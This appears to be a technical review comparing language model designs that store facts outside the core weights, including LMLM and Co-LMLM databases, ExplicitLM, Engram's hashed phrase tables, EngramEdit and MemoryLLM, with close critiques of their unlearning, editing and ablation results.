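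The benchmark uses a statistical test to compare the resulting model with one that never trained on those ten authors. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models. A second score, utility, measures how well the model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general.

Most unlearning methods train the model further. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the material to be forgotten. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes the model away from the unwanted answers more gently, and SimNPO is a variant of it. Zhao and colleagues instead deleted the ten authors' entries from the LMLM's database and left its weights unchanged. All the models below started from the same Llama model with about a billion weights.

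| Method | Utility | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.60 | 10⁻¹³ |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 10⁻¹¹⁹ |
| SimNPO | 0.58 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| NPO | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| LMLM, entries deleted | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Gradient ascent ruined the model, and SimNPO kept it useful but didn't pass the forgetting test. NPO passed, but the model lost a quarter of its utility. Deleting entries from the database passed with no loss of utility. The LMLM's score of 0.55 isn't directly comparable with the other scores, because part of it depends on probabilities that have to be calculated differently when the text contains lookups. *Co-LMLM* reports the same pattern for its own model.

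This is good evidence that the masked loss works when the annotations are complete, but unlearning is easier on TOFU than it would be in practice. The authors in TOFU are invented, so the model's other training data could not have mentioned them. GPT-4o annotated all 4,000 answers, and the researchers knew exactly which entries to delete.

A real fact can have many entries in the database. Wikipedia mentions Marie Curie's birthplace on many pages, and Co-LMLM makes a separate entry for each mention it marks. Because the system always returns the best match, deleting one entry may just lead it to return another with the same fact. A person would have to find all of these entries, but can't search the keys for them because the keys are vectors. Searching the values for "Warsaw" would also return entries for everyone else born there.

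### What remains when the database is switched off

*Co-LMLM* tested what the weights still hold by preventing the model from producing its lookup marker, which forced it to answer from its weights alone.

| | Ordinary twin | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, lookup off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
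| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The team concludes that the design "genuinely shifts factual knowledge" from the weights to the database. The large drops show that the model depends on its database, but checking whether the facts are stored only there requires comparing the last column with the first. SimpleQA and PopQA are little help here because the twin also gets few answers right, so Co-LMLM could not have learned much less. TriviaQA is more informative, because the twin had learned a fair amount and Co-LMLM without lookup scored half as high.

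The other two results are harder to explain. Without its database, Co-LMLM still completes a third of the T-REx sentences correctly, and its biographies are more accurate than those of a model that was free to memorise everything. The second result also appears in two smaller comparisons between models trained only on Wikipedia, with scores of 18.0 against 10.4 and 18.7 against 10.0. Results for the original LMLMs were mixed, because with the database off, the two smallest scored higher than their counterparts on FactScore and the two largest scored lower.

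Some of this is probably guessing. One T-REx item begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" and accepts "actor" as the answer. A model with no information about Sahni could get this right from the words that usually follow such an opening. FactScore measures the accuracy of the claims a model makes, so a model can raise its score by making safer claims. Co-LMLM learned to produce a marker wherever a specific fact belongs, so blocking the marker may lead it to write vaguer sentences, which are more often true. Counting the claims in each biography and checking how specific they are would help test this.

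The weights also certainly contain some facts, partly by design. The instructions for annotating the first batch of documents excluded anything an educated adult would know without looking it up, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The model therefore learns such facts in its weights, as an ordinary language model does.

The model can pick up other facts by accident when the annotators miss them. In a check of 25 Wikipedia documents, the annotators missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6 per cent. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, did most of the checking. Even at this low rate, a fact that appears 10,000 times in the training text will appear about 260 times without a lookup, if the annotators miss mentions at random. That may be enough for the model to learn it, since Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a model may need to see a fact a few hundred times to learn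 it well. In about 2 per cent of the annotations, the question also revealed a fact that it shouldn't have.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the core needs some knowledge to form good queries. When Co-LMLM had to name the director of *The Photo*, it retrieved a cinematographer and then a photographic magazine. It might have done better if its weights had stored the fact that *The Photo* is a film.

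Switching off lookup is also a fairly weak way to search for leftover facts. The model has learned to open a lookup before it states a fact. Blocking the marker puts it in a situation it never encountered in training, so it might fail to produce a fact that its weights contain. The test also takes only the model's most likely answer to each question. Someone trying to extract the facts could reword the questions, collect many answers, or briefly retrain the model to answer without lookups. Researchers use such attacks to recover facts that unlearning had supposedly removed.

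Any such test would need a way to separate memory from guessing. TOFU does this with a comparison model trained without text about the ten authors. To do the same for real people, researchers could train one LMLM on all of Wikipedia and another without any text that mentions a chosen group of people, then try equally hard to extract facts about the group from both. If they extracted no more from the first model, its weights probably hold nothing about those people that couldn't be guessed from the other text. This would be expensive for large models but feasible at the sizes used here.

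### Readable questions or better answers

The original LMLMs write their queries in words, so a person can read both the query and the answer. Co-LMLM uses a hidden state as the query, so only the answer is readable. To measure the benefit of hidden-state queries, the team trained a third model, LMLM-Asker, which writes a plain question before each fact.

| | LMLM-Asker | Co-LMLM |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 7.5 | 21.7 |
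| TriviaQA | 15.4 | 36.9 |
| PopQA | 43.2 | 50.6 |
| FactScore | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Time to form a query | 28.6 ms | 2.2 ms |

Hidden states did better than written questions on every test and were 13 times faster. The paper argues that they can carry more of the context than a short question does, which seems plausible. But LMLM-Asker relied on a separate, general-purpose model to turn its questions into vectors, while Co-LMLM trained its own vectors for this task. Some of the gap may therefore come from the search rather than from putting the question into words. Testing LMLM-Asker with an equally well-trained search would show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable query.

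The stored entries are also less readable. A triple such as (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769) makes sense on its own, but a Co-LMLM entry may consist of a long vector and the word "Warsaw", and a person has to open the source document to find out what fact it records. But the link to the document lets the reader check whether the source supports the entry.

Some of what was lost may be recoverable. Training pulls each query towards the vector of a question with the same answer, so a tool could take the query from a puzzling lookup, search a large list of questions for the closest ones, and display them as a rough translation. The tool would have the same weakness as the decoder that Graves and colleagues used on the DNC's memory, because it could only suggest questions on its list.

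Keys made from hidden states also tie the index to one version of the model. Developers usually fine-tune a language model before releasing it, for instance to make it follow instructions. This changes the weights and therefore the hidden states, so the new queries may no longer match the old keys. *Co-LMLM* lists this as an open problem. Rebuilding the index would mean running the new model over the whole collection again. The original LMLM is less affected because it uses a separate encoder to turn its written queries into vectors, and that encoder doesn't change when the model does.

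Both teams describe their models and training sets as small, and they tested mainly facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, such as who directed a film or when a politician was born. Nobody yet knows whether a model with hundreds of billions of weights would leave such facts out as reliably, or whether it would learn more of them from mentions that the annotators miss. Neither team tested whether the core is easier to understand. It is an ordinary transformer that may hold fewer facts, but its hidden states now also serve as search queries.

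### ExplicitLM: readable entries inside the network

Yu's ExplicitLM also stores knowledge as text, but its memory bank is inside the network, and the layers fetch entries from it as they compute. To avoid comparing a query with every entry, the system splits each key into two halves and searches them separately, which takes roughly a thousand comparisons per half instead of a million. This leaves 16 candidates, and a second step picks the best match. Gradients can pass through both steps, so the search trains along with the rest of the model.

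However, only the frozen fifth of the bank is guaranteed to stay as written. Training gradually changes the other entries to improve the model's predictions. A person can still display a changed entry as tokens, but the tokens may not form a sentence, or may form a false one. An LMLM's database doesn't have this problem, because training never alters it.

Freezing more of the bank would keep more of it readable, but accuracy on a test of relations between entities was usually best with about 40 per cent frozen and declined beyond that. The questions in the main tests also came only from frozen entries, so good results don't show whether a reader can still make sense of the changed entries.

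Some evidence suggests that the model uses what it fetches. On the relations test, at least one layer had fetched a relevant entry for 71 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 23 per cent of the wrong ones. In a more direct test, replacing the top candidate in two layers with the most relevant entry in the bank raised accuracy from 90.5 to 92.3 per cent. The entries therefore affect the answers, though only slightly on this task.

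ExplicitLM gave the remaining 29 per cent of its correct answers without fetching a relevant entry. An ordinary transformer with no memory bank scored 91.9 per cent on the same test after the same amount of training, close to ExplicitLM's 92.7 per cent, presumably because two names are often enough to suggest how they are related. So even when ExplicitLM fetches a relevant entry and answers correctly, someone reading the entry can't be sure the answer came from it.

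## Engram: a lookup table for common phrases

ExplicitLM stores its entries as tokens, which a person can at least display. Most memory tables inside networks hold learned vectors instead. Their designers wanted to increase the model's capacity. A table can have billions of weights, but the model fetches only a few rows for each token, so enlarging the table adds almost no computation. Some tables, such as MemoryLLM's, have one entry per token, while Engram's has entries for short phrases.

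### Searching a million keys in halves

*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) describes an influential early version. It is a key-value lookup that uses only the k best matches, and it searches in halves, much as ExplicitLM does. The design builds its keys from two lists of 1,000 half-keys each. Every pairing of a half-key aᵢ from one list with a half-key bⱼ from the other counts as a full key, which gives a million keys without storing them. The query splits into halves q₁ and q₂, and a pairing's score is

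score(i, j) = q₁ · aᵢ + q₂ · bⱼ

The search takes the k best half-keys from each list and ranks only the k × k pairings between them. These always include the k best pairings overall. If aᵢ isn't among the k best in its list, k other half-keys would score higher with the same bⱼ, so no pairing that includes aᵢ can be among the k best overall. With k = 16, the search makes 2,000 comparisons and then ranks 256 pairings.

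*Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) likens the pair (i, j) to the row and column of a grid. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) kept the method for larger tables because the keys change throughout training, so an ordinary search index would need constant rebuilding. In all these designs, the query is a learned vector, so nobody can tell from the text alone which rows the model will fetch.

### An address made from the text

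Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced Engram in January 2026 in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that transformers waste computation by piecing together names and stock phrases every time they occur. Their example is "Diana, Princess of Wales". Earlier researchers had used a language model to put into words what the hidden state at "Wales" represented after each layer. It represented a country in the United Kingdom in the first two layers, a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales by layer 5, and Diana herself only at layer 6.

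Engram looks such phrases up instead:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, accents or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent.
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three. A run of n consecutive tokens is called an n-gram.
3. Eight hash functions for each length turn the n-gram into row numbers, each for a different table.
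4. The system joins the 16 vectors in those rows into one long vector, e.
5. A gate scales the result before the model adds it to the hidden state.

A hash function is a fixed calculation that scrambles its input into a number within a given range. Suppose two tokens have the numbers 3 and 5. Multiplying them by 7 and 11 gives 21 and 55, combining those bit by bit with "exclusive or" gives 34, and the remainder after dividing by 13 is 8, so the pair goes to row 8 of a table with 13 rows. The tokens 2 and 3 give 47, which also leaves a remainder of 8, so the two pairs share a row. This is called a collision. In another table with 11 rows, the pairs would go to rows 1 and 3, which is why Engram uses several tables.

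The longest key covers three tokens, so if each word is one token, the keys at "Wales" are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". Neither includes "Diana". The table can supply the title that the ordinary model computed by layer 5, but the core still has to connect that title to Diana.

The rows for a phrase are the same wherever it occurs, even if it means something else there or a collision has corrupted a row. The gate α reduces the effect of unsuitable rows. The model computes a key k = W_K e and a value v = W_V e, and compares the key with the current hidden state h:

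α = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d ), output = α · v

Here norm rescales a vector so that its entries have a typical size of 1, d is the length of h (2,560 in the main model), and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Without any learned scaling, a cosine similarity of 0.05 between h and k gives a gate of 0.93, and a similarity of −0.05 gives 0.07, so a small change in direction can open or close the gate. A short convolution then adjusts the output by mixing in a few earlier positions.

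The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows from cheaper memory before the layer needs them. In a test with a table of 100 billion weights, fetching them this way slowed generation by at most 2.8 per cent. Cheng and colleagues built Engram for this kind of efficiency, not to make the model transparent.

### Trading experts for rows

The models in these experiments are mixtures of experts. Each block has many alternative feed-forward layers, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, leaving most of the weights unused. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion weights. They kept the total size and the computation fixed, and varied how they divided the spare capacity between the table and the experts.

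The models did best with 20 to 25 per cent in the table. In the larger models, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109, and perplexity from about 5.61 to 5.53. With about 60 per cent in the table, the models did roughly as well as with no table. Beyond that they did worse, so lookups could not replace computation.

The team then trained two models with 26.7 billion weights each on the same 262 billion tokens. The baseline had 72 experts to choose from in each layer, while Engram-27B had 55 and used the freed weights for a table of 5.7 billion weights.

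| | Experts only | With Engram | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about obscure things) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| CMMLU (broad knowledge, in Chinese) | 57.9 | 61.9 | +4.0 |
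| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but its table of results shows 3.0. The larger figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test, so the abstract's number may come from the wrong row.

### Layer 5 with a table, layer 12 without

Cheng and colleagues argue that reasoning improves because the table handles work the early layers would otherwise do, which leaves more of the network for harder problems. They checked this explanation in two ways.

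The logit lens takes the hidden state after each layer and feeds it straight into the model's final output layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. This gives a set of next-token probabilities for every depth. Someone can then measure how far these are from the model's actual output with the KL divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities p and q are identical. If the final output gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an early layer gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. In the models with Engram, the early layers were closer to the final output than in the baseline.

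Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares layers from different models, whose individual numbers have no reason to match. For each layer, researchers run the same phrases through the model and make a table of how similar each pair of hidden states is. CKA measures how well two such tables, K and L, agree:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, corrects for the averages, multiplies matching entries of the two tables, and adds up the products. If both layers place Diana near Prince Charles and far from the Danube, the score is close to 1.

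The team applied CKA to the last tokens of the names of people, places and organisations. For each Engram layer, they found the five most similar baseline layers and took a weighted average of their positions. Layer 5 of Engram-27B corresponded to about layer 12 of the baseline.

The Engram paper's conclusion that Engram is equivalent to a deeper network goes beyond the evidence. Two layers can represent names similarly but differ in what they can compute, and the paper compares them at the end of a name, where a phrase table should help most. Comparing them halfway through a logic puzzle would be more informative.

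The result also doesn't mean that the core is simpler. Engram-27B has the same 30 layers as the baseline, and if the table frees some of them from having to recognise names, they will learn to do something else during training. The early layers might then do more complicated computation than the baseline's. Cheng and colleagues did not test how much of the core's behaviour researchers could explain.

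### Reasoning gained more than recall

Moving weights from the core to the table raised the score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, by 5 points and hardly changed the score on PopQA, which tests factual recall. If the table only stored facts and the core only reasoned, recall should have improved and reasoning should have stayed the same or become slightly worse.

Part of the explanation is that the comparison kept the total size equal. Experts can store facts too, and Engram-27B gave up 17 of them per layer to make room for the table. Many facts could therefore have moved from the experts to the table with little net change in recall. The benchmarks also don't divide neatly into knowledge and reasoning. ARC-Challenge requires some knowledge of science, and scores on the Chinese knowledge tests rose almost as much as those on BBH.

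Even so, the result is hard to fit with a clean split between facts and reasoning. Engram comes closer to separating fixed local patterns from whatever depends on wider context. Recognising "Princess of Wales" as a title takes factual knowledge, but it is also part of reading a sentence, so a table that stores such phrases helps with nearly every task, including ones that need no outside knowledge. Attention seems to benefit as well. In a comparison of models that had the same loss before training on long texts, Engram-27B found several planted items in a long document 97.0 per cent of the time, compared with 84.2 per cent for the baseline.

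Anyone who removes the Engram table to study the model without its stored facts also removes part of the model's ability to recognise words that belong together.

### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues suppressed only the table's output in the trained model. The model then kept 29 to 44 per cent of its score on tests of factual knowledge and 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. They conclude that the model stores its parametric knowledge mainly in the table.

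Without its table, Engram kept only 29 per cent of its TriviaQA score, or about 15 points out of 50.7, which is a suspiciously large drop. An ordinary model with 4.1 billion weights that never had a table scored 33.0 after the same training. Co-LMLM without lookups still reached half its twin's score on TriviaQA, even though its training discouraged its core from memorising facts, and Engram's training did not. Some of Engram's loss may therefore come from disruption. If the core relied on the table to recognise "Princess of Wales", it could fail to retrieve facts about her that its own experts still hold. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model had never run without its table in training, so they interpret only the most and least affected kinds of test. Briefly retraining the model without the table, on text that contains none of the tested facts, would help to show which facts the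 core still had.

Two released models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, now contain tables of this kind. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the tables take up 40 per cent of the model's files. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives reasons similar to DeepSeek's for using them: they add capacity for very little computation, and their addresses allow fetching in advance. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of the tables to zero in both models.

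| | Table on | Table off | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 30% |
| DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 83% |
| DeepSeek, CMMLU | 89.5 | 81.4 | 91% |
| Qwen, PopQA | 39.6 | 26.7 | 67% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 75.4 | 65.7 | 87% |
| Qwen, CMMLU | 88.8 | 84.3 | 95% |

Both models kept most of their TriviaQA score, unlike Engram-27B. DeepSeek's model lost most of its score on PopQA, which asks about more obscure things. Its answers were still well formed but factually wrong. A plausible explanation is that the core learns facts that occur often in training, even if the table also holds them, and depends on the table for rare ones. Even if this is wrong, these tables fail the test of exclusivity by a wide margin, since nothing in their training stops the core from learning the same facts.

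A smaller experiment shows how easily a drop in performance can be overinterpreted. *User as Engram* (2026) describes writing facts about individual users into hashed rows. With the memory pathway off, its model kept all of its reading ability and 93.3 per cent of its factual recall, so most of those facts must be stored somewhere else. The paper nevertheless takes the difference between the two results as evidence that the facts are in the pathway.

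A network can also end up barely using its table. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, trained two models with hashed tables for two- and three-token phrases. In both, the gates had closed by the end of initial training, averaging between 0.0001 and 0.0031 at every point where the table fed into the network. Deleting the 1.77 billion weights of the larger table changed the loss by less than 0.001.

Vollmer suggests that the layers before the table already combined neighbouring tokens, and that collisions made the rows too noisy to be worth using. Collisions seem unlikely to be the whole reason, because Engram-27B's tables had only about a third more rows each than Vollmer's. The gates may matter too, because Engram's compares the hidden state with a key computed from the retrieved rows, while Vollmer's compared it with a fixed learned vector. Vollmer's gate therefore could not distinguish a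 useful row from a corrupted one, and the best option in training may have been to close it altogether.

### Which rows made a difference

Engram's lookups are unusually easy to trace. Before the model runs, anyone with the text and the hash functions can list every row it will fetch. But the model fetches rows at every position, whether or not they are useful, so the list alone is not very informative. The gates show how strongly each lookup fed into the core.

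Cheng and colleagues published pictures in which the gates open at the ends of names and stock phrases, such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way", "By the way" and "Princess of Wales", and at Chinese idioms and historical names. The model keeps four parallel versions of its hidden state and has tables at two layers, so each token has eight gates. Not all of them follow a pattern people can interpret, and the team showed only the ones that best matched meaningful phrases.

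Chen and colleagues measured the gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash more systematically and found that they tend to be larger for rare phrases than for common ones. In "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate is 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model correctly answered Anthony Burgess, but it answered Ellen Gilchrist after the team compressed the tables to about one bit per number.

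Their compression experiments also provide the best evidence that the gates indicate which rows matter. Compressing every row to one bit lowered the PopQA score by 3.87 points. The team then gave a second bit to 41 per cent of the lookups, chosen by an importance score that combines the size of the gate, the size of the row and how strongly that table feeds into the core. This recovered 96 per cent of what a second bit for every lookup would have recovered. Choosing lookups at random recovered 41 per cent, and choosing the most frequently used rows recovered 34 per cent.

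On PopQA questions, 1 per cent of the lookups at the deeper of the two table layers carried 54 per cent of the total importance, so an auditor could concentrate on a few rows. But the phrase alone is not enough to predict a row's influence, which also depends on the core. One row for "a good" had a gate energy (the sum of its squared gates) about 57 times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason".

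The rows are not readable, since each one in DeepSeek's model is a list of 256 learned numbers. Chen and colleagues found that the gate depends on only one or two of the 256 directions, so a couple of numbers capture most of a row's effect on the gate. What the row adds to the hidden state uses nearly all of the directions. This makes the size of a row's contribution fairly easy to find, but its content hard to interpret.

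Several phrases that occur in real text may share a row, so a row number does not identify a phrase. Each table in DeepSeek's model has about 16 million rows, while the model's merged vocabulary allows about 9.8 billion different pairs of tokens, most of which never occur in real text.

### Rewriting a phrase's vector

Someone who wants to change a fact in such a table can't type in the new one, but can calculate new vectors. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, do this in four steps:

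1. The model rewrites the question about the fact in several ways, because different wordings activate different n-grams.
2. An optimiser searches for a single change to the table's output, at the last token of the subject's name, that makes the model predict the new answer in all the wordings.
3. The system records which n-grams each wording uses.
4. It solves for changes u to the n-grams' vectors that add up to the desired change b in each wording, and penalises large ones:

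minimise Σ ‖(sum of u in this wording) − b‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The penalty λ is higher for short and common n-grams, which many unrelated texts also use.

Suppose one wording contains "of Marie Curie", where the pair "Marie Curie" has a penalty of 1 and the three-token phrase has a penalty of 0.1. The solution puts 83 per cent of the change into the longer phrase and 8 per cent into the pair. A new question containing "by Marie Curie" uses only the pair, so it gets 8 per cent of the intended change and the edit will probably fail. With ten wordings that each have a different word before "Marie Curie", the pair's vector gets 48 per cent of the change.

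Cai and colleagues tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model that adds its phrase vectors without a gate. The table shows success rates after 2,000 edits from CounterFact, the set of false statements released with ROME.

| | Original wording | New wordings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit, which changes the experts | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
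| Training phrase vectors on the original wording | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Changing the experts did much more damage to unrelated answers than changing the phrase vectors, even when the vectors were trained with the simpler method. When the team switched off the updates for one fact, the model mostly went back to the old answer, while switching off the same number of other updates made no difference. On questions that require several steps, a model that wrote out its reasoning was nearly three times as accurate with EngramEdit as with the best rival method, probably because writing each intermediate name activates the edited vectors for that name.

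These are strong results for editability, but they don't address two likely problems. The method treats each n-gram as having its own vector, but in a hashed table, an edit would also affect any other phrase that shares the row. CounterFact also tests for side effects only on other subjects. An edit to Marie Curie's birthplace changes vectors that the model also uses for questions about her husband or her Nobel Prizes, so testing those questions would be more demanding.

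The failures are at least easy to trace. About 2 per cent of the new wordings used none of the vectors edited for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on new wordings. Over 92 per cent of the new errors on unrelated questions occurred when the question used an edited vector. A ROME edit alters nearly every number in a shared matrix, so nobody could trace its failures this way.

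### Codes in place of phrases

*Lngram* (2026) describes how to avoid collisions by computing the address differently. The model converts its hidden state at each position into several short codes, then combines the codes at neighbouring positions into row numbers. Every combination has its own row. With four possible codes, for example, the pairs need 16 rows, and code 3 followed by code 1 goes to row 3 + 1 × 4 = 7.

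A successor, *Lngram v2* (2026), reports that its codes have stable associations with meanings, so people can count and search them in a way they can't with continuous hidden states. This would make a code a more informative address than a phrase, because it could distinguish the Princess of Wales in a history book from a pub with that name.

These lookups are harder to trace than Engram's. The codes come from the hidden state, so an observer has to run the model to find out which rows it will use, and has to work out what a code means before the row number is informative. The rows still contain learned vectors.

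## MemoryLLM: feed-forward layers that depend only on the current token

MemoryLLM's feed-forward layers receive only the current token, whereas Lngram's lookups depend on the hidden state and Engram's keys include neighbouring words. This restriction covers every feed-forward weight in the model, while Engram only added a table. MemoryLLM's designers, at Apple, also had a different motive from DeepSeek's. They wanted to let people study what feed-forward layers store, and faster generation was a second benefit.

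### A query that nobody can read

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) accept in *MemoryLLM* that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories, but they see two problems with earlier studies of them. One is that it takes a lot of work to look by hand for patterns in the text that activates each key, as Geva and colleagues did.

The other problem is that the query is the hidden state, and earlier layers have already mixed context into it. The same word therefore produces a different query in every sentence and at every layer, so no one can list all the queries a key might be compared with.

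Calling a feed-forward layer a memory does not by itself separate memory from computation. Guo and Chen (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in Transformers*, replace each feed-forward layer with attention to a shared knowledge base. They prove that if the entries are fixed, this attention reduces to an ordinary feed-forward layer, so they expect the design to perform exactly like a standard transformer. The query is still the hidden state, so the lookup depends on context as well as the current token.

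MemoryLLM changes the query. In an ordinary block, the feed-forward layer receives the hidden state after attention has added to it:

X̃_L = X_L + Attn(X_L)

X_{L+1} = X̃_L + FFN(X̃_L)

In MemoryLLM, it receives X₀, the learned vector that each token has before the first block:

X_{L+1} = X_L + Attn(X_L) + FFN(X₀)

Attention works as before. Each layer has its own feed-forward weights and its own rescaling of X₀, which made training converge better. A token therefore gets a different output at each layer, but its output at a given layer is the same in every context. If "Curie" is a single token, layer 10 adds the same vector for it in a biography as in a physics paper.

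### Three million entries

The vocabulary is finite, so a computer can work out every feed-forward output in advance. The largest MemoryLLM has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, 24 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. That gives about 3.1 million output vectors, and

128,256 × 24 × 2,048 ≈ 6.3 billion numbers

The table of precomputed feed-forward outputs takes up 12.6 gigabytes at two bytes per value. The model can look up these outputs instead of computing them, and the table can be kept in cheaper storage. In the team's test, MemoryLLM with the table took 14.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 21.5 for an ordinary model.

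The table has nearly eight times as many numbers as the 805 million feed-forward weights that produced it, but it contains no extra information. Much of it is redundant. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 raised perplexity on Wikitext-2 only from 24.35 to 24.44.

This design lets researchers check claims about the memory. Someone who thinks a key responds only to place names can test the key on all 128,256 tokens, instead of a sample of its best matches, and find every exception.

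### Clusters of names and punctuation

Jaiswal and colleagues call their analysis the token-key-value framework. Modern feed-forward layers have three matrices, and the framework treats the rows of one as keys kᵢ and those of another as values vᵢ. The third, the gate, supplies a factor gᵢ that strengthens or weakens each key. For a token with the rescaled vector q,

cᵢ = (q · kᵢ) × gᵢ, output = Σ cᵢvᵢ

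Suppose a layer has three keys, and a token's scores against them are 3, 1 and −2, with gate factors of 0.5, 0 and 0.1. Multiplying each score by its gate factor gives coefficients of 1.5, 0 and −0.2, so the layer adds 1.5v₁ − 0.2v₃, where v₁ and v₃ are the value vectors paired with the first and third keys. The real model has 5,464 keys per layer. Its scores and gate factors depend only on the token, so a token's coefficients never change with context.

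The team computed each token's list of coefficients and grouped tokens with similar lists. In the first layer, the groups made sense to a human reader. Some contained punctuation marks, others personal names, place names or words with a shared grammatical property. The clustering was strong in all 24 layers, though slightly weaker in the middle ones.

The MemoryLLM paper also counts how many coefficients are far larger than the rest for an average token. The final layers have the most, which the paper takes as a hint that information about a token converges on a limited number of keys there. However, a higher count could also mean that the output depends on more keys, and the count doesn't measure how much of the output these large coefficients account for.

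The clusters are weaker evidence than they appear. Trained language models usually give similar words similar starting vectors, and similar vectors have similar dot products with any set of keys. The first layer might therefore produce clusters of names and places even if its keys were random. The paper does not report clustering the starting vectors themselves or repeating the analysis with random keys, either of which would show how much the trained keys contribute.

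The clusters also show only which keys tokens activate, not what the values add to the hidden state. "Warsaw" and "Vienna" activate much the same keys, but a fact about Warsaw depends on what distinguishes it from Vienna, which the clusters don't show. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that people could edit knowledge or suppress toxic output by altering particular keys, but they didn't test this.

### Turning the memory down

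Removing a single layer's table from MemoryLLM caused the largest losses in the first few layers, on all eight tests, and made little difference in the middle layers. In an ordinary model, the losses were high at both ends of the stack and lower in between. MemoryLLM's middle tables may be redundant partly because every layer receives the same token vector, so several can learn the same thing. If so, removing them all at once could do much more damage than removing any one.

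In another experiment, the team multiplied every feed-forward output by a factor α, which they lowered from 1 to 0.5. They had sorted the tests into those that mostly need recall and those that mostly need reasoning.

| Test | Paper's category | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-2 (perplexity, lower is better) | Recall | 24.3 | 53.7 | +121% |
| LAMBADA | Recall | 36.1 | 10.9 | −70% |
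| ARC-Easy | Recall | 51.6 | 31.7 | −39% |
| SiQA | Recall | 78.3 | 53.8 | −31% |
| HellaSwag | Reasoning | 37.2 | 33.0 | −11% |
| Winogrande | Reasoning | 52.3 | 50.1 | −4% |
| PIQA | Reasoning | 70.2 | 68.0 | −3% |
| BoolQ | Reasoning | 62.1 | 61.3 | −1% |

The paper concludes that feed-forward memory matters more for recall than for reasoning. Two of the reasoning tests can't support this. Winogrande offers two answers per question, and MemoryLLM scored barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall. In BoolQ, which uses yes-or-no questions, about 62 per cent of the correct answers are yes, so a model that always answered yes would have matched MemoryLLM's score with its memory intact.

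The other multiple-choice tests fit the conclusion better. Guessing scores 25 on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag and 50 on PIQA. At half strength, the model kept only a quarter of its lead over guessing on ARC-Easy, compared with 65 per cent on HellaSwag and 89 per cent on PIQA. (SiQA usually means a test of social common sense on which models of this size score around 40, so the 78.3 may come from SciQ, a science quiz.)

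LAMBADA is in the wrong category. The task is to predict the last word of a passage, and LAMBADA's makers chose passages where people need the broader context to guess it. The test therefore measures the use of context, yet its score fell more than any other. LAMBADA and perplexity also require the exact next word from the whole vocabulary, while the other tests only require choosing among a few answers. This may explain some of the apparent difference between recall and reasoning.

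### The price, and how Flex-MemoryLLM reduces it

Language models whose feed-forward layers ignore context perform worse than standard models of the same size. The table below compares models trained on 50 billion tokens. "Active" weights are those the model still computes with after storing its feed-forward outputs.

| | Total weights | Active weights | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on Wikitext-2 |
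|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 737M | 737M | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 20.9 | 27.3 |
| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 22.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary | 265M | 265M | 23.2 | 32.2 |

At 737 million weights, MemoryLLM was clearly worse than the ordinary model, and it didn't catch up even with 1.2 billion. It does better if we count only active weights: with 245 million, it beat an ordinary model with 265 million. Active weights matter for the cost of running a model, but total size is a fairer basis for judging how much ability a model loses when its feed-forward layers are context-free.

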